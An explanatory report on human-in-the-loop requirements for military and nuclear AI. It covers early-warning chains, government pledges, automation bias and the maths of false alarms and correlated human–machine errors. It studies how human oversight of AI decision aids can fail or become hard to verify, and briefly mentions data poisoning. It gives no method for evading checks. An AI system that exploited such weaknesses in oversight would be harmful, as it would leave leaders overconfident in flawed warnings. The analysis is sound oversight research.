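# Does keeping humans in military AI decisions ensure crisis stability?

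## What is a human in the loop, and how is it meant to keep a crisis stable?

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves. In military affairs, this has become the usual answer to the fear that AI might start or widen a war without any government choosing to. The fear is greatest with nuclear weapons, because nobody can call back a launched missile. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and other governments have made similar promises.

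Such a promise covers only the last step of a long process. In the earlier steps, armed forces also use software, and increasingly AI, to watch for an attack, interpret sensor data and draw up possible responses. Whoever makes the final decision therefore does so with a machine's help, which makes it harder to judge whether the promise still prevents unwanted wars.

### In, on and out of the loop

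The vocabulary comes from debates about weapons. The best-known definitions are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on autonomous weapons sets them out. A weapon has a human in the loop if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. An example is a missile that steers itself to a tank the soldier chose. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody needs to intervene once the weapon is switched on. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because the radio link has died, a weapon with a human on the loop still attacks, while one with a human in the loop selects no target of its own.

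The same machine can fall into more than one class. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 Just Security article, gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril markets it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each target. The human stays in the loop partly because of a rule, which commanders can change faster than engineers can rebuild the drone.

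Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision aid gives a person warnings, assessments or recommended actions but does not act itself. Official texts call it a "decision-support system", and most military AI is of this kind (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). One example is the Maven Smart System, which American headquarters use to find and process targets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a team of 20 at the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. CSET also quotes the American admiral Brad Cooper, who promised in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and added that AI can cut work that takes hours or days to seconds.

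The Pentagon's directive exempts systems that are not weapons, such as Maven. According to Just Security, it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to a commander would fit among the official categories, which the White House ordered the Pentagon to review in 2026. In nuclear affairs, "human in the loop" has an older meaning, which covers more than giving or withholding consent at the end. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) describes a person who checks and analyses reports from the warning and communications systems, deals with technical faults, and makes the launch decision.

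### How a crisis becomes a war that nobody wanted

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis feels pressure to strike first. The idea owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war because each worried about what the other feared. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to, and that the other expects the same of him.

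In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) showed that if both men calculate coolly, and each knows how likely the other is to shoot simply because he prefers to, then fear of the other's fear makes neither more likely to shoot. Either that likelihood is already high enough to make one of them shoot, or neither has a reason to. Something else has to start the spiral. Nervousness is enough, because each man can see the other growing jumpy.

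An imperfect warning system will have the same effect, even when both players are perfectly rational. Its owner may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or miss a bomber by taking it for a seagull. Schelling called the chance of recognising a real attack *R* and the chance of attacking on a false alarm *B*, and wrote *B* = *f*(*R*), with *B* rising as *R* rises. For a given expenditure, a government that demands less evidence before it responds will miss fewer attacks but respond to more false alarms. A government that grows more afraid tends to demand less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent then has reason to be more afraid and to demand less evidence in turn. This is a mechanism for inadvertent escalation, a step towards war that results from error or misreading and that nobody intended as such.

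"Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, so the remedy must include constraining decisions as well as preventing accidents. A human in the loop is one such constraint. Schelling, however, preferred a force that could survive a surprise attack and still retaliate, which strategists call a second-strike capability. A government with submarines at sea or missiles in hardened silos can wait for better evidence, and an opponent who knows this has less reason to hurry. A government that relies on launching its missiles within fifteen minutes has to choose, at every alarm, between possibly starting a war by mistake and possibly losing its ability to retaliate.

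The same reasoning applies to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to bring AI into nuclear affairs in dangerous ways than states that fear losing their forces. If that is right, human approval is most valuable when the person can withhold it without putting the state's ability to retaliate at risk.

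### One warning, from sensor to leader

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The American system, which is the best documented, has more than 250 components, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). Its early warning system consists of the satellites, radars and software that detect and report a possible missile attack.

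A satellite should detect the heat of a missile's rocket engine within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland then pick up the missile in flight. Processing hubs combine these feeds with intercepted signals and other intelligence, and match satellite detections to radar tracks to filter out errors. An American alert requires detection by at least two independent kinds of sensor, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). But Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, thinks indications from the current infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

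The next step is classification. Software calculates the trajectory, the likely point of impact and the time left, and analysts compare the track with intelligence databases to judge whether the alarm is genuine. The results appear on maps and dashboards in the command centres. Meanwhile, officers hold a series of scripted conferences by secure link. According to Hays, the early ones assess the warning, a missile attack conference confirms the launch details and coordinates the response, and a last one oversees the sending of orders. The president joins, hears an assessment and a set of options, and may choose a prepared plan from the briefcase that a military aide carries or, if time allows, ask for another. The decision is the president's alone, and neither the generals nor Congress can overrule the order.

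Automation has been part of this chain for decades, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes. Much of the detail is secret, and Saltini and colleagues had to infer the likely place of newer AI from official statements and open technical literature. Their account comes to roughly this:

| Stage | What software already does | What newer AI might add |
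|---|---|---|
| Detection | Separates warheads from other objects on radar | Faster recognition of unusual patterns |
| Fusion | Brings raw sensor feeds together | Quicker combination of more kinds of data, with fewer false alarms |
| Classification | Raises alerts at preset thresholds; computes trajectories | Better separation of warheads from decoys; signs of changed enemy behaviour |
| Summary | Feeds maps and live displays | A single picture drawn from far more intelligence |
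| Options | Presents choices and their consequences; runs "what-if" simulations | Recommended courses of action; strike options under constant revision |
| Decision | Nothing; composes the coded order afterwards | Nothing, on the stated policy of US Strategic Command |

According to the Congressional Research Service's brief on the authority to launch, missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the American coast in half that. Detection, conferences and launch procedures must all fit into the same half hour, so some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Hays gives a similar 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack, and only minutes for regional, submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles.

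The ten-minute figure assumes that the president wants to fire before the incoming missiles land. This is called launch on warning, and American policy permits but does not require it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, defenders of the present arrangements respond to worries about haste by arguing that American forces can survive a first strike and that a president may simply wait. The Congressional Research Service adds that they also doubt any president would now read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Critics answer that the Cold War produced several false alarms, and that a president without the option of a hasty launch would have to wait for better information. On either view, much of the time pressure is a choice, though it might not feel like one to a president who has just heard that the silos may be destroyed within fifteen minutes.

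### What the person is there to do

Behind the promise of a human in the loop stand four expectations, which are not always kept apart.

The person is meant to catch false alarms. There is no set of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated ones, as Horowitz observes, and a real crisis may look different. A person can also know things that no sensor measures, such as that the equipment is new or that the reported attack is too small to make sense. A Soviet officer dismissed a false alarm in 1983 for roughly these reasons.

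The human in the loop should slow events down. People need time to confer and to doubt, and Schelling allowed that the top decision-maker might prove "too indecisive, or too wise" to react at a computer's pace. This delay helps crisis stability, but it is in tension with the reasons armed forces give for buying decision aids. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays and Messmer both suggest that quicker and clearer warning could give leaders longer to deliberate, which would reconcile the two aims unless commanders used the extra time to act sooner.

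Officials and leaders are also supposed to bring political knowledge to the conference. A satellite can measure heat, but judging whether the government that owns the missile has any reason to start a war requires knowledge of its intentions, recent messages and history. This context helps a person reject a false alarm in peacetime, but in a crisis it may make the same person more likely to believe one, when doing so is most dangerous. Hays sets his own scenario in such a crisis, after diplomacy between Russia and NATO has collapsed and Russian forces have dispersed their mobile missiles. An ambiguous heat signature looks more like an attack in that setting than it would on a quiet day.

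Last, the person should bear responsibility for the decision. Cortino and Murphy define a human in the loop as the person with both the authority to use lethal force and the moral responsibility for using it. Responsibility may make a leader more careful, and it gives others someone to hold to account. But it is the one expectation that a person can meet while deciding badly, since a president who orders a launch on a false alarm still bears full responsibility for it.

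### A picture that machines helped to make

The other three expectations depend on what the person knows. The leader approves or refuses based on information that machines helped to produce. If the sensors, the fusion software or the summary are wrong, even a careful leader may weigh the wrong options. Messmer worries that when AI systems recognise patterns in ways people cannot easily follow, operators will have neither the time nor the information to challenge a mistake. The Arms Control Association fears that leaders could end up "more trapped by AI advice than empowered" by it.

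Part of this predates AI, since leaders in 1960 could not see over the horizon either and relied on radar. AI increases how much interpretation the machine's output contains. An officer has to work out what a radar track means, but when an AI system reports that an attack is under way, with a confidence score and a ranked list of replies, it has already done most of that work.

The leader is not the only human involved. Analysts check the software's output at several points, though Saltini and colleagues concede that short timelines leave much of the calculation to pre-configured programs. Horowitz, who discusses the arguments of AI-risk sceptics in detail, adds that armed forces test their systems strictly and that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. These are real protections, and they work best when the people checking the output have another source of information. A president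 with eight minutes and one assessment can always say no, but needs other evidence to weigh against the assessment to have a good reason for doing so. Much of the other information that reaches the conference has passed through the same processing hubs.

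## What have governments promised to leave to humans?

Governments have at different times promised human control over different parts of military decisions, often in similar language. Some promises cover only a leader's order, while others also cover the software that produces a warning. The promises also differ in whether they are binding and whether an outsider could tell if a government broke them.

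### The widest wording

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out the Biden administration's nuclear policy, promised to keep a human in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Executing a decision means passing on the order and carrying it out. Informing one means telling the president what is happening, which includes early warning. Read plainly, the promise requires a person somewhere between the sensors and the president, as well as in passing on and carrying out the order.

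The American pledge to keep a human in the loop for critical actions does not keep AI out of the warning system. It also does not specify which actions are critical or what the person has to do. An analyst with twenty seconds to accept a track that software has already classified is in the loop, and so is one who spends an hour with the raw data. The Arms Control Association wants every nuclear power to adopt the American policy, but complains that there is little detail on how governments would carry it out. The Biden administration repeated the pledge in October 2024, in a framework for AI in national security.

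Britain and France joined the United States in making almost the same promise in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Britain's own Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, from the same year, makes a narrower promise to keep "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, however the country's strategic systems use AI. Political control concerns who gives the order, so a prime minister could keep it while relying entirely on software for warning of an attack.

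The first version of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, included the "informing and executing" clause on nuclear weapons. The final text of November 2023, which more than fifty governments have endorsed, leaves the clause out, although the Arms Control Association still credited the declaration with it a year later. The final text covers military AI in general and still asks states to train the people who use these systems to understand their limits and to guard against automation bias, which is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It therefore acknowledges that the human check can itself fail, which the nuclear pledges do not.

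### Promises about the launch decision alone

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had said this jointly with the United States. The statement covers only the decision itself, so a leader who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would still be complying with it.

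Congress set a similar limit a month later in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, the yearly law that sets American defence policy. Section 1638 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and it names the working of the weapons, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The 2022 review covered both informing and executing those decisions, while section 1638 covers only executing them.

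The omission seems deliberate. According to Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final say over nuclear use. Encode, an advocacy group, helped develop the section and led a coalition that included former defence officials and arms control experts, so its account is well informed but hardly neutral. It argues that using AI in early warning will strengthen human decision-making. The argument has some force. In Schelling's terms, a better warning system can miss fewer real attacks without raising more false alarms, and a leader who trusts the system has less reason to act on a poor warning. Anyone drafting a ban would also have to decide which of the software already in the warning chain counts as AI.

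The Arms Control Association thinks it is too early to rely on such algorithms even to recognise patterns in early warning data, because they lack real attacks to learn from. Encode's statement does not address this problem. Both groups want a person to give the order. Whether section 1638 sets its limit in the right place depends on whether anyone can test warning software well enough to justify using it, a judgment the law leaves to the Pentagon.

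Congress has since considered going further. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act that would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee did not include a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Under the committee's draft, software could compile the target list and recommend a strike, as long as the president made the decision to launch. Gillibrand's bill would also have limited AI's role in shaping the options that the president sees.

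The draft is not yet law. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own version and the one the House of Representatives passed in July. The announcement does not mention human control, so it does not show whether the nuclear ban survived the negotiations. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions on 8 December.

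### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The fullest public account of their agreement comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to CNBC on 20 November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

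The first promise would apply to a single drone choosing a single target, while the others apply only to major operations, and Bessent did not say what makes an operation major. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used, since an officer who loads data into a targeting system is involved in what it does. But the new understanding is broader than the old one because it is not limited to nuclear weapons. It would also cover the conventional attacks that a nuclear crisis would probably begin with.

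The agreement Bessent described appears in no written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Trump said that the two sides had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). For now, the agreement rests on Bessent's summary of a conversation, which does not quite match China's.

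### Russia and the General Assembly

Russia has been the most reluctant of the large nuclear powers. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged Russia and China to match the American, British and French promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. China partly did so in Lima six months later, but Russia made no comparable joint statement with the United States that year. In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has accepted that human control matters but argued that each state should choose its own form of it, which would let a government describe almost any arrangement as human control.

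In 2025, the UN General Assembly went further than any of these governments when it adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. The Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to declare that command, control and communications systems that use AI will remain under human control and will not start a launch decision on their own. Much like the "informing and executing" clause, this covers the systems as well as the decision. More than 110 states voted for the resolution. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it, although the United States had voluntarily made a similar promise three years earlier.

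### Ordinary weapons and the software behind them

A crisis between nuclear powers is likely to involve drones, ships and conventional missiles long before anyone considers a nuclear launch. The main American rule for these is Directive 3000.09, the source of the definitions of in, on and out of the loop. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), this means that someone has to judge how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but nobody has to control it by hand. A commander who studies an area and decides to release a weapon there has met the standard, even if the weapon then selects its own targets. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop, although people often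 cite it as proof that America keeps one there.

It does require three senior officials to agree before the formal development of an autonomous weapon begins, and a slightly different three to agree before the armed forces use it. Any of them can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review if there is an "urgent military need". Such a need would most likely arise in a crisis, so the review could be waived when a mistake would be most dangerous.

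The directive may also change soon, or may already have changed. The version described here dates from January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon's wider guidance has put speed first. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop its contractual limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against it.

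Both chambers' drafts of the fiscal 2027 act would put some of this into law. The House version gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and calls for procedures that identify which commander authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. The Senate committee's version is much more specific. It would require that operators have a way to intervene and enough data to monitor the system, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. Liang adds that the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that these systems work against realistic opponents, in a year when the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. A separate section would have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes essential military skills. This matters for human control because an officer who can no longer do the work unaided would struggle to correct the machine.

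None of these weapons rules covers decision aids. An earlier law, the defence act for fiscal 2026, comes closer. It requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, and to set security standards against threats such as data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a system learns from so that it later gives wrong outputs. These provisions deal with the quality of the information, which the nuclear promises mostly leave out. But the assessment method is not due until June 2027, and the first assessments are not due until January 2028. The assessments are compulsory only for "major" systems, those with at least 500 users a year in the department. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful and consequential systems may have fewer users. A tool that only a few warning officers and a president's advisers use could easily be one of them.

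### Who could tell if a government broke its promise

| Commitment | Does it cover the information behind a nuclear decision? | Does it bind? | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes, through the word "informing" | No; a later administration can change it | No outside check |
| Political Declaration, final text, 2023 | Not specifically; it asks for trained users of all military AI | No | No inspections |
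| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | No | No procedure |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | No; it allows AI in early warning | It is law, but only a statement of policy | Congress, through ordinary oversight |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Yes, for command, control and communications | No | No inspections |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Not mentioned | No; no published text | No procedure |
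| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | No; it covers weapons only | Within the Pentagon, which can waive or rewrite it | Congress, through notices and reports |
| Senate committee draft, fiscal 2027 | No; it would ban AI only from the launch decision | Only if enacted | Congress and the testing office |

The US Congress holds the checks that exist. The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason and the expected duration, and until 2029 it must report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Congress can use this information to monitor the Pentagon, but Chinese and Russian generals have much less information. How far a promise can reassure a rival who cannot check it is a separate question.

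Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions are harder to verify than limits on missiles. A satellite can photograph a silo, and inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, but a command centre looks the same from outside whether an officer studies each warning or just clicks to accept it. Broader promises are even harder to verify. An inspector could verify that humans control the launch decision by knowing one procedure, but checking that they control everything "critical to informing" it would require access to the warning software, the data behind it and what the analysts do with the results. All of this is among a nuclear power's most closely guarded secrets.

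A government could break the wider promise without meaning to. The Arms Control Association notes that the old American command and control system has several layers of human oversight built in, and the United States is now modernising that system. If engineers automate those layers one at a time, each change may look like a routine upgrade, and the president will still make the decision.

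## How much does a human check help when the machine is wrong?

A leader who makes the final decision can refuse a bad recommendation, and promises of human control rest on the hope that refusals will stop most machine errors. The main argument against relying on this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The person who decides sees information that machines have already processed.
2. Errors in that information are hard to spot from the output alone.
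3. Pressure makes people check less.
4. So the person will approve some actions that the facts do not justify.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways come close to this argument in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They write that decision aids shape the available choices before a human gets involved, and that people in a hurry struggle to check the recommendations independently.

### How secure are the premises?

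Machines in any modern warning system process the information before people see it, and how far they process it matters. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagine an algorithm trained to detect signs that a crew is fuelling a missile. The display could read "fueling", which is what the algorithm detected, or "preparing to launch", which is a conclusion. The wording could mislead a leader even if every sensor worked, because an analyst who reads "fueling" may look for more evidence, while one who reads "preparing to launch" may assume that somebody already has.

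The evidence that errors are hard to spot comes mostly from office tasks. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed people answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Participants could check them against the whole article, the three most relevant passages, or an explanation written by a language model. Those with the explanation worked quickly but were less likely to notice a wrong answer, while those with the passages judged about as well as those with the full article. The test was hard because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Still, the results suggest that people catch more errors when they check a machine's output against the source than against more machine output.

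Better displays do not always make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people reviewing AI agents' work missed small but important errors. With a redesigned display, the reviewers found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

The claim about pressure is the least secure. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools "robust", but *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings mixed and cites studies on both sides. In the latter study, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. A time limit did not make them abandon a correct judgement for bad advice more often, but when they did, their final estimates were less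 accurate than those made without a limit.

These results might be consistent if people under time pressure stick with whatever came first, whether the machine's advice or their own view. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) says earlier experiments suggest this. Pressure would then help protect people from the machine's errors if they had already formed a view, but in a warning chain the machine's assessment usually comes first. Higher stakes may not help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose took longer to decide yet deferred more to wrong advice, although the difference in deference was only a trend.

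Even if all three premises hold, it follows only that a person will approve "some" wrong actions, which would also be true of someone who stopped 99 bad recommendations in 100. Whether human review keeps a crisis stable depends on how many errors get through and when.

### The same alarm in peacetime and in a crisis

An invented example shows why the timing matters. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks, and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods in which there is no attack. Let *p* be the chance of an attack in a given period, before anyone has looked at the detector. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

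P(attack | alarm) = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 in peacetime, a million such periods would contain 100 attacks. The detector would catch 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 9% of the roughly 1,100 alarms would be real, so an officer who doubted every alarm would usually be right.

Now suppose that a crisis raises *p* to 1 in 100. In a million periods there would be 10,000 attacks, and the detector would catch 9,900 of them and give 990 false alarms. An alarm would then have a 91% chance of being real. The detector gives about as many false alarms as before, but the officer has far less reason to doubt any of them.

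False alarms are hardest to reject in the crisis, when rejecting them matters most. An officer can reasonably believe an alarm then, since there is a 91% chance that it is real. But 1 alarm in 11 is still false, and launching in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war that the two governments might otherwise have avoided.

The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody can measure. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* notes that such probabilities may be fuzzy because there is so little evidence to estimate them from. A leader who put *p* at 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 10,000 would think an alarm had a 91% chance of signalling a real attack, when the chance was 9%. Leaders estimate the chance of an attack partly from intelligence assessments, which decision aids also help to prepare. A machine that makes the other side look more hostile than it is can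 therefore mislead a leader without raising a false alarm.

The American record fits the peacetime half of the example. When one kind of sensor reports a possible launch, officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) hold a missile display conference, the lowest level of alarm. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives yearly figures that add up to 999 such conferences between 1977 and 1983. There were six threat assessment conferences, the next level up, in the same years, and no false alarm is known to have reached the missile attack conference, which brings in the president. In peacetime, officers who could consult a second kind of sensor were very good at rejecting false alarms.

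Nobody has a comparable record for crises, but the procedures seem to have changed in crises in the way the example would predict. The paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about the likelihood of an attack. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence, so a crisis could supply one sign and a single false alarm the other. During a crisis, officers could also count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

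Barrett and colleagues built a model on these procedures, which they assumed were still in use. Its average estimate is a 2% chance per year that the United States or Russia launches in response to a false alarm, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. In the model, crises take up less than 1% of the time but account for about half of the risk, partly because the researchers assumed that a report from one kind of sensor is enough in a crisis. They had no past case of a leader facing a serious false alarm in a crisis, so they let the chance of a launch in response range from zero to 100%. The estimate is much more useful for showing which assumptions matter than as a forecast.

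Leaders may also respond to an alarm without launching. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, observes that responding to a warning often takes less confidence than interpreting it. A government may raise its readiness or move forces as a precaution before it knows what the warning means. Its opponent sees this and has reason to raise its own estimate of *p*, which makes the opponent's next false alarm more convincing. This is Schelling's spiral again, and it can happen even if a person approves every step.

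### When a second check is not independent

Suppose a person reviews each alarm from the hypothetical detector and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. If the person's mistakes are independent of the detector's, the review cuts the rate of false alarms that get through from 1 in 1,000 periods to 1 in 20,000.

Suppose instead that in half of the false alarms, whatever fooled the detector also fools the person. The person then wrongly confirms all of those and 5% of the other half, or 52.5% of all false alarms. The review now cuts false alarms by a factor of 1.9, even though the person is as skilled and attentive as before.

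If the software mistakes a wildfire's heat signature for a missile, an officer who can see the signature in the same feed may notice that it is not moving. But if the fault is in the satellite, or in the program that combines the feeds, everyone who looks at the map will see a missile track, and studying it for longer will not help. The officer needs a source that does not depend on the faulty part, such as a radar with its own data link or a telephone call to the site.

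Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at the rate

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one checker misses 10% of false claims and a second misses 5%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.5% of false claims. If the second misses only claims that the first also misses, both miss 5%, so the second misses half of the claims that get past the first. Testing each checker separately would not reveal this overlap. Their agreement would not reveal it either, because they agree whether both are right or both are wrong.

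Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should add a second AI system, trained on different data with a different algorithm, to its existing requirement for two kinds of sensor. Results from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 language models in pairs on the same factual claims, suggest that a second system might help only a little. In one set of measurements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Two warning algorithms that used different sensors might do better than language models, which learn from much of the same text.

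People differ from software more than one program differs from another, but people and software can still find the same cases hard. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites breast-screening research in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult to diagnose were also difficult for AI. A faint or ambiguous missile track might well be difficult for both too.

A fault that the human and the machine share is worse if nobody realises they share it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses correlation neglect, in which people treat a machine's advice as separate from what they already know, although both draw on the same evidence, and so count that evidence twice. More information can never leave a fully rational user worse off, but the paper proves that even informative advice can harm a user who makes this mistake.

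The invented example shows how large the mistake can be. Suppose the reviewer also confirms 95% of real attacks. The chance that an attack is under way is then:

| What the leader has heard | Peacetime | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 9% | 91% |
| An alarm and an independent confirmation | 65% | 99.5% |
| An alarm and a confirmation that shares the fault in half of false alarms | 15% | 95% |

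In peacetime, a leader who wrongly assumed that the human confirmation was independent of the machine would think an attack more likely than not when the true chance was 15%. In the crisis, the same leader would put the chance of a mistake at about 1 in 200 when it was really about 1 in 20. Adding a human check without telling leaders what it shares with the machine could therefore make them too confident.

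Even a reviewer who is misled by the same fault as the machine half the time still stops nearly half of all false alarms, and halving the chance of an accidental nuclear war would be a major benefit.

### The cost of rejecting more alarms

Telling officers to be more sceptical would lead them to reject more real alarms as well as false ones, because they cannot tell which are false. The reviewer in the example rejects 5% of real attacks, which raises the number missed from 1 in 100 with the detector alone to about 6 in 100.

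Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, analyse this trade-off using signal detection theory. A detector, human or machine, has a sensitivity, which is how well it separates signals from noise, and a threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before it reports a signal. Schelling's trade-off arises from moving the threshold, because a higher threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Only greater sensitivity can reduce both.

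The theory also gives the best threshold. A decision-maker should act only if the evidence is more likely to appear in an attack than in its absence by a factor of at least

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The alarm in the example is 990 times as likely during an attack as in a quiet period. If a mistaken launch and a failure to launch in time were equally bad, that ratio would need to reach 9,999 to justify launching in peacetime but only 99 in the crisis. A rational leader would therefore ignore the alarm in peacetime and launch on the same alarm in the crisis. But if a mistaken launch were more than ten times as bad as a failure to launch in time, the ratio required in the crisis would rise above 990, and the leader should wait. A second-strike capability makes a failure to launch in time less harmful, so it raises the ratio required to justify a launch.

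Adding a person to a good detector may also help less than expected. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and a simple alarm, each with a sensitivity of 1, can reach about 1.3 together. If the alarm's sensitivity is 2, the same person and the alarm together reach only 2.06. Both results assume that the person has separate information and gives the alarm exactly the right weight. A person who trusts a good alarm too little makes the combined result worse than the alarm alone.

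In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure how much a person working with a machine determines the outcome. They define the human share as the fraction of the uncertainty about the final action that remains once the machine's classification is known. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, this share falls below 20%, although the person can overrule every recommendation. The person in their model is perfectly rational and follows the machine because it is usually right. Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

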